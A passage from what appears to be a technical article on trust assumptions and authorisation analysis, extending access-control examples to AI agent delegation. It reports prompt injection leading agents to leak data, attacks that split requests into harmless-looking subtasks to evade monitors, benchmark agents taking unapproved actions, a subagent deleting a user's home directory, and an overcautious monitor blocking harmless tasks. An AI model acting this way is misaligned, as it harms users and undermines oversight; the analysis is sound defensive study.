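| Cedar in AgentCore | The analysis covers all requests, without history | Tool calls go through the gateway | The Cedar rules match the administrator's wishes | The identity tokens are valid |

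Translating ordinary language into a formal language is a particular weakness. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a benchmark in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of LLM translations into the planning language PDDL had the right meaning. FORGE can also use an LLM to write its policies as Datalog rules, but its guarantee does not cover that step.

FAVA shows that a correct proof can help little if the steps around it are too cautious. An LLM converts the task and the recorded events into a graph of permissions, and a solver checks the graph against the policy. The solver's result is sound for the graph, but the system also blocks a request if the LLM's reading of the task leaves its risk unclear. Zhang and colleagues report correct decisions in 90.5% of 801 cases. In the two largest test sets, however, FAVA allowed only 1 of 16 harmless tasks in the first and 2 of 56 in the second. Because most cases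 in these sets were violations, a monitor that refused everything would have scored 92.6% on the first, compared with FAVA's 90.8%, and 84.4% on the second, the same as FAVA.

A restriction can also disappear after someone has written the policy correctly. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The policy records both the content and the recipient, but the system then issues a credential that merely permits sending mail. The mail service validates the credential correctly and would deliver anything to anyone. To exclude this, Zhou and Zhang require:

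α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it, and E(M(P)) is everything these let the agent do. The function α translates those effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. An e-mail to Bob would be in α(E(M(P))) but not in ⟦P⟧.

A program can check this condition if the policy and the tool descriptions are written in a simple enough language, such as Datalog. The descriptions also have to stay accurate. If a new version of a summarising tool starts sending documents to an outside service, the old check no longer applies, even if the tool's name and arguments stay the same.

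## Where assumptions about who trusts whom fail

The company's main result is that everyone with access is always an employee. It depends partly on an entry in the restriction rule that stops HR from withdrawing statement 5, which makes managers employees. Without the entry, HR can withdraw the statement, and the company reaches this state:

| Role | Members with statement 5 | Members without it |
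|---|---|---|
| HR.manager | Alice | Alice |
| HR.employee | Alice, Bob, Carl | Bob, Carl |
| SA.access | Alice, Bob | Alice, Bob |

The containment fails even though nobody has gained access, because Alice still has hers through statements 1, 3 and 7 but no longer counts as an employee. If HR withdrew statement 6 instead, Bob and Carl would stop being employees, but the containment would still hold because statement 2 admits only employees, so Bob would lose his access too.

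Even with the entry in place, the containment does not keep Eve out. If HR appoints her as a manager, whether by mistake or for a bribe, she joins both HR.employee and SA.access, so everyone with access is still an employee.

None of the nine entries in the restriction rule covers this, because the company wants HR to keep hiring. Trust in HR's choices is implicit in the word "employee". Gollmann (2006), in *Why Trust is Bad for Security*, recalls that computer security once distinguished a trusted component, whose failure could violate security, from a trustworthy one, which came with evidence that it would not fail. HR is trusted, but the analysis contains no evidence that it is trustworthy. Singer and Bishop (2020), in *Trust-Based Security; Or, Trust Considered Harmful*, define trust as relying on someone without monitoring or controlling them, and argue that vulnerabilities come from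 such relationships.

The company can include this hidden trust in the analysis by comparing HR's list with one that someone else keeps. Suppose the payroll office defines a role Payroll.paid. The requirement that everyone with access is also on the payroll fails, because HR can appoint Eve without telling payroll. If SA admits only people on both lists, HR can no longer let Eve in by itself, although HR and payroll together still can.

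### An authorised agent acts for the wrong person

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. When one customer gave the name of the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing data.

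The compiler wrote to the billing file at the customer's request but with its own authority, and the operating system checked only the compiler's authority. A program in this position is now called a confused deputy. An analysis of reachable states will miss the problem if the model records only which program performs each action, because the compiler is allowed to write to the billing file in every state. The log does not reveal it either, since it shows only a permitted write. To find the fault, the analyst has to model who made each request and require that billing data change only on behalf of the billing staff.

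Hardy concluded that systems need capabilities, which are unforgeable references that identify a file and carry the permission to use it. The customer would then give the compiler a capability instead of a file name, and a customer without permission to write to the billing file would have no capability for it. The combined principal "B for A" in the 1993 calculus can serve the same purpose, because the file server can require both the compiler and the customer to have permission.

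Prompt injection makes AI agents particularly easy to mislead. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) considers an agent that is allowed to read confidential documents and to e-mail outsiders. If the agent is misled into doing both, it leaks data without exceeding either permission. Muruaga's monitor records the session and refuses any action that would complete a prohibited combination.

Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into each run, after the first legitimate call, so that the test of the monitor did not depend on how well a model resists attacks. On AgentDojo, the monitor cut the rate of successful data theft to zero, from between 75% and 100% depending on the domain. A separate check against the task's declared purpose cut destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0% and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. The protection also lowered the completion rate for legitimate tasks by 8.6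 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other. The proof covers only combinations that someone has listed. The monitor, like SentinelAgent's intent check, cannot stop a harmful action that fits both the agent's permissions and its declared purpose.

Popular software for building agents leaves the problem to developers. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined the defaults of three frameworks and of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and analysed MCP's authorisation specification. They considered four threats: misleading an agent, reusing a stolen token, gaining extra permissions, and taking over a sub-agent with excessive permissions. The three frameworks prevented none of these by default. MCP gave partial protection against stolen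 tokens, because each token works with only one server.

Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product that provides the missing controls, and they chose the requirements themselves. The basic finding is still credible, since anyone can check the code and none of the frameworks is presented as an authorisation system. They also cite an independent audit that reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph.

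The tests of their own authorisation broker are less informative because the results follow from the design. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 possible actions with a shared token but only 1.5 on average with the broker. The shared token permits every action, while the broker permits only those in the delegated subtask. A misled agent could still do harm within that subtask.

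### Trust passes to strangers

Suppose HR lets a recruitment agency choose contractors by adding the statement HR.programmer ← Agency.contractor, which the restriction rule allows. The agency can now decide who counts as an employee, and any manager can delegate access to the people the agency adds. SA agreed to rely on HR but may never have heard of the agency.

Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, object to the idea that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C, because B can then add to A's trust assumptions without involving A. Transitivity also works against public-key cryptography's ability to keep trust local, which they consider a great strength. Christianson (2013), in *Living in an impossible world*, adds that trust in security protocols usually stands in for certainty, so the less trust people need, the better. When trust spreads involuntarily,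 people lose control of the risks they face and may not know about them.

One reply is that the risk spreads whether or not anyone agrees to it. According to *Transitive Trust*, a lecture slide from Columbia University, if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C, often without knowing it, and a network of such relationships is only as secure as its weakest link. Singer and Bishop note that trust is not really transitive, though people in computer security usually assume it is. Herald, Clarke and Christianson, in *A non-transitive trust model for key distribution*, find the same assumption in the usual methods for distributing public keys.

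Much of this disagreement comes from using "trust" to mean both exposure and judgement. Exposure is transitive wherever the rules pass authority on, as RT's simple inclusions do, but judgement is not, because SA's reasons for relying on HR are not evidence about the agency. An analysis goes wrong if the analyst extends a good opinion of HR to the agency and assumes that the agency's roles, like HR's, will not change.

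To compute the exposure, a program can start from SA.access, follow every inclusion and list everyone whose statements could add a member. An unfamiliar name on the list is a warning sign. The company might then require HR to name each programmer individually. RT cannot enforce that requirement, so the company would have to make HR.programmer growth-restricted and repeat the analysis for every new hire.

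### Restrictions get lost between agents

Delegation can also pass on a task without the limits that came with it. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often AI agents overstep such limits when nobody is attacking them. Its benchmark contains 600 office tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. Each task gives the agents work to do but requires the user's approval for certain actions. In one task, the agents have to check pending payments to suppliers and prepare a batch, but must not issue the payments before the user approves, even though they have the tools to do so.

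Xu and colleagues ran the tasks with a single agent, with networks of two to eight equal agents, and with hierarchies in which supervisors pass work down to the agents that use the tools. These are averages over five models:

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Equal agents | 86.1% | 0.7% |
| Hierarchy, one level | 93.9% | 2.7% |
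| Hierarchy, two levels | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Hierarchy, three levels | 98.6% | 19.8% |

Larger networks of equal agents were no more likely to overstep their authority, so the number of agents does not explain the increase in deeper hierarchies. Depth may not be the only cause, because deeper hierarchies also involved more handovers and tool calls.

Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to agents weakening or dropping the user's restriction when they restate the task. More than seven in ten of these losses occurred at the first handover. But their figures only partly support this explanation. With the model Qwen3.7 Plus in three-level hierarchies, agents took unauthorised actions in 33.5% of tasks, while the language model that reviewed the records found a weakened or missing restriction in only 1.3%. In a sample labelled by people, the reviewer missed about one loss in six, far too few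 to explain the difference. Most of the agents that overstepped the restriction had apparently received it intact.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed the opposite pattern. Teams of Sol agents lost the restriction in 44.7% of runs but rarely did anything unauthorised. But when Sol supervised agents running the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, the hierarchies took unauthorised actions in 24.9% of tasks, compared with 1.0% for Sol alone and 9.4% for Nano alone. Testing each model separately would not have revealed this higher rate. The results for teams of Sol agents may come from fewer tasks than the others, because all the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which would be unlikely with 600 tasks.

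The benchmark also compares two repairs, one of which is attenuation with a policy passed along the delegation chain. This prevented every unauthorised action, but it blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the tasks required and lowered task completion by up to 36.3 percentage points. The delegating agents could not foresee what later agents would need, so they removed too many permissions.

The other repair is a monitor that checks each call against a policy derived from the user's original request and stored outside the agents. It blocked at most 3.5% of required calls and reduced unauthorised actions with every model, though not to zero. The remaining violations are hard to interpret because the tests automatically approved every call the monitor flagged for the user's confirmation. A language model writes the policy, so this method can still fail if the model misreads the request.

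Xu and colleagues describe an incident from July 2026, citing statements by the affected user and by OpenAI. The user had asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project directory, but a subagent ran a delete command that destroyed most of the user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed the incident and traced it to an agent with full access to the file system, which the user's request had never authorised. If the agent had been able to write only to the project directory, the operating system would have blocked deletions anywhere else.

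### Independent agents act together

Some policies are safe only if two parties do not cooperate. In the cheque example, Alice and Dan can together complete any payment. Suppose the company's restriction rule also prevents HR from adding managers or programmers and prevents Alice from adding delegations. Eve then never gains access. If the analyst drops only the assumption about programmers, HR can hire Eve, but nobody delegates to her. If the analyst drops only the assumption about Alice, she can delegate to Eve, but Eve is not an employee. The policy passes both checks, but Eve gains access if HR and Alice act together.

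Agents can also fail together without colluding. If two agents run the same model and read the same malicious document, both may follow its instructions, so having one approve the other's work adds little protection.

Muruaga's threat model assumes by default that the attacker controls only one principal and cannot act across sessions, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who reads a confidential document in one session and sends it from another. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) cites an attack that splits a request into harmless-looking subtasks that together violate the policy. The attack succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. Agents can also pool the information each is allowed to read, so checking what each agent can infer on its own may miss a leak.

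Each agent's log looks normal in these cases, so an investigator has to combine the logs to see the violation. Before deployment, an analyst can repeat the check with every pair of principals untrusted, then every group of three, and record the size of the smallest group that can break the requirement. For the cheque policy, that size is two. If one manager had to initiate a payment and two others had to authorise it, it would be three. This change would make conspiracy harder, but one absent manager could then delay more payments.

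### Revocation arrives late

A server may keep accepting a revoked credential until it expires, but a model with one shared state leaves out this delay. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, calculates how much an agent can do in the meantime. If a credential stays valid for another minute, a person who makes one request per second can make 60 requests with it, while an agent that makes 100 per second can make 6,000.

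Parakhin simulated four ways of limiting the damage, with time divided into steps and an agent making 100 requests per step:

| Method | Maximum number of unauthorised requests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The credential expires after 60 steps | speed × lifetime | 6,000 |
| The system checks the credential when the agent uses it | speed × (network delay + checking delay) | 2,400 |
| The authority immediately notifies everyone | speed × network delay | 500 |
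| The agent must renew the credential after 50 requests | 50, at any speed | 50 |

A limit on the number of requests works at any speed because a faster agent reaches it sooner. The authority refuses to renew the agent's credential.

The simulation mostly repeats the formulas, and these four results did not vary over ten runs, so they are not evidence about real networks. The limit also applies to each credential separately, so an agent with ten credentials could make 500 unauthorised requests, and even one request may be enough to delete a database. Parakhin works for Okta, which sells identity management software, but the argument for the limit is simple enough to check by hand.

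Some actions no longer need a credential by the time it is revoked. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a remote worker serves two independent sources of authority, A and B. Under A's authority, an agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with a service provider. The system then cancels the task, revokes the token and confirms that the agent's local process has ended. All three steps succeed, but the message is still in the queue, so the worker can complete the reservation. Shutting down the worker would also stop its work for B.

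Zhu and Wang's protocol handles this case in four steps:

1. It ends A's authority at a recorded moment, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it.
2. Each service sets up a fence, a point after which it refuses any operation that relies on A's authority.
3. The services account for every message between them, including those still in transit.
4. Work that B independently authorises may continue, but only after the system records that it no longer relies on A.

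If any evidence is missing, the protocol reports the result as indeterminate. In the tests, late operations went through both when the system only cancelled the task and when it ended the authority without setting up fences. They were rejected in runs with fences. All 17 test cases gave the expected result, but the tests used no real service providers. The protocol does not undo operations that a service accepted before its fence was in place.

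A server that stores only current permissions may be unable to process a revocation. *ResidualAuth* gives an example in which an organisation delegates a permission to agent 1, which delegates it to agent 2. In a second version, the organisation also delegates directly to agent 2. Both agents have the permission in both versions, but if the organisation revokes its delegation to agent 1, agent 2 loses the permission only in the first.

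With N agents, at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) different states can be identical in who can reach whom through delegations and still require different decisions later. For ten agents, that is about 35 trillion states. The proof arranges the agents in a chain and adds any selection of shortcuts. A shortcut has no effect on who can reach whom until someone revokes the other delegations to the same agent.

The server therefore has to keep a record of the delegations rather than rely on a language model's reading of a summary. When four models received only a short extract of the events, each answered at most 2 of 16 pairs of such cases correctly. When they also received the correct decision from a trusted source, each answered 15 or 16 pairs correctly.

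Permissions may also need to change before anyone revokes them. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) considers a chain in which A delegates to B and B delegates to C. If an attacker takes over A, C's credential remains valid. Their model narrows C's permissions as soon as the system receives a warning about A, and refuses the request if required information is missing. They have not tested the model experimentally, and it depends on something else to detect the attack. Tallam points out that permissions can also become outdated without an attack, for example when someone leaves a team while an agent is still working on a task.

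### The identity behind a name is false

Every method so far takes the identity of each principal as given. Singer and Bishop describe a case where that assumption failed. In NFS, a protocol for sharing files over a network, the client computer identifies the user making each request, and the server cannot check this. An attacker who broke into systems at many universities and research centres between 2003 and 2005 exploited this at one site to open files as any user he chose, without needing a software bug. In the logic of "says", the server had accepted that each client computer speaks for every user.

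A false identity can also defeat separation of duty. The cheque policy compares names, so if Alice controls Dan's account, she can initiate a payment under her own name and authorise it under his. No state in the model violates the rule, because the model treats the two names as two people.

Most agent frameworks pass around bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker instead ties each token to the identity of the program that may use it. It accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens, but a stolen token still worked if the attacker could also present the victim's identity. Dantuluri and Sundi state that the design assumes attackers cannot do this. They also cite a study of 7,973 remote MCP servers, over 40% of which offered tools without any authentication. In the same study, all 119 tested servers that used OAuth, a common standard for granting access, had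 at least one authentication flaw.

The log contains the expected name even when the identity is false, so detection usually depends on other signs, such as one credential appearing in two places at once. Short-lived credentials tied to a particular machine reduce the risk. Singer and Bishop suggest that an organisation with an expensive scientific instrument allow remote control only from workstations that the organisation configures and monitors. It still has to trust the people who manage those workstations, but it knows who they are.

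### Testing each assumption

Singer and Bishop propose a way to find trust relationships. The analyst starts with whatever needs protection and lists everyone and everything that can access or change it. The analyst then does the same for each item on the list, and so on, until it seems reasonable to stop. The organisation can then eliminate, reduce, monitor or accept each relationship.

Combining this with formal analysis gives a practical procedure:

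1. List every trust assumption, including those outside the restriction rule.
2. Negate one assumption at a time and leave the others unchanged.
3. Repeat every check that previously succeeded, and record which results change.
4. Repeat the procedure for pairs of assumptions, and for larger groups if time allows.

For a restriction rule, negating an assumption means removing one entry. This only adds reachable states, so a requirement that already failed will still fail, and the analyst can skip it. Three of the company's requirements held originally: everyone with access is an employee (containment), Alice always has access, and somebody always has access. The table shows what happens to them:

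| Assumption the analyst drops | What becomes possible | Results that no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| SA will not add to SA.access | SA admits Eve directly | Containment |
| SA will not add to SA.manager | SA makes Eve a manager without HR | Containment |
| HR will not remove statements from HR.employee | HR withdraws statement 5 | Containment |
| SA will not remove statements from SA.access | SA withdraws statements 1 and 2 | Alice's access and somebody's access |
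| SA will not remove statements from SA.manager | SA withdraws statement 3 | Alice's access and somebody's access |
| HR will not remove statements from HR.manager | HR withdraws statement 7 | Alice's access and somebody's access |
| SA will not add to SA.delegatedAccess | SA accepts delegations from other people | None |
| SA will not remove statements from SA.delegatedAccess | SA withdraws statement 4 | None |
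| HR will not add to HR.employee | HR counts visitors as employees | None |

Based on the table, SA could improve the policy by replacing statement 1 with SA.access ← SA.manager ∩ HR.employee, so that both routes to access require the person to be an employee. The containment would then depend only on SA not adding to SA.access, instead of on three assumptions. But Alice's access would depend on four assumptions instead of three, because she would also lose it if HR withdrew statement 5.

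The last row shows a limit of the method, because the company would certainly object if HR counted visitors as employees. The list therefore also has to include what each role is supposed to mean, along with other assumptions that a restriction rule does not express:

| Assumption | How to negate it in the model |
|---|---|
| An agent acts only for the right person | Let it make any permitted request on anyone's behalf |
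| HR.employee contains only real employees | Compare it with a list that someone else keeps |
| Two agents act independently | Put them in the same coalition |
| Revocation takes effect immediately | Let the server keep using a withdrawn statement for several steps |
| Bob's key belongs to Bob | Let an outsider make statements and requests in his name |

Li and colleagues expect each interested party to choose its own restriction rule according to whom it trusts. SA might trust its own conduct and test HR's, while HR does the reverse.

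Testing every pair of the company's nine entries takes 36 checks, in addition to the nine single ones. If the analyst only wants a set of assumptions that is enough for one result, they can go through the list once, dropping each assumption in turn and restoring it only if the result fails without it. None of the remaining assumptions can then be dropped without losing the result.

The order in which an analyst drops assumptions can determine which ones must be kept. In the example where HR and Alice together let Eve in, the analyst can drop either the assumption that HR will not hire programmers or the one about Alice's delegations, but must then keep the other. The company can therefore choose whether to rely on HR or Alice.
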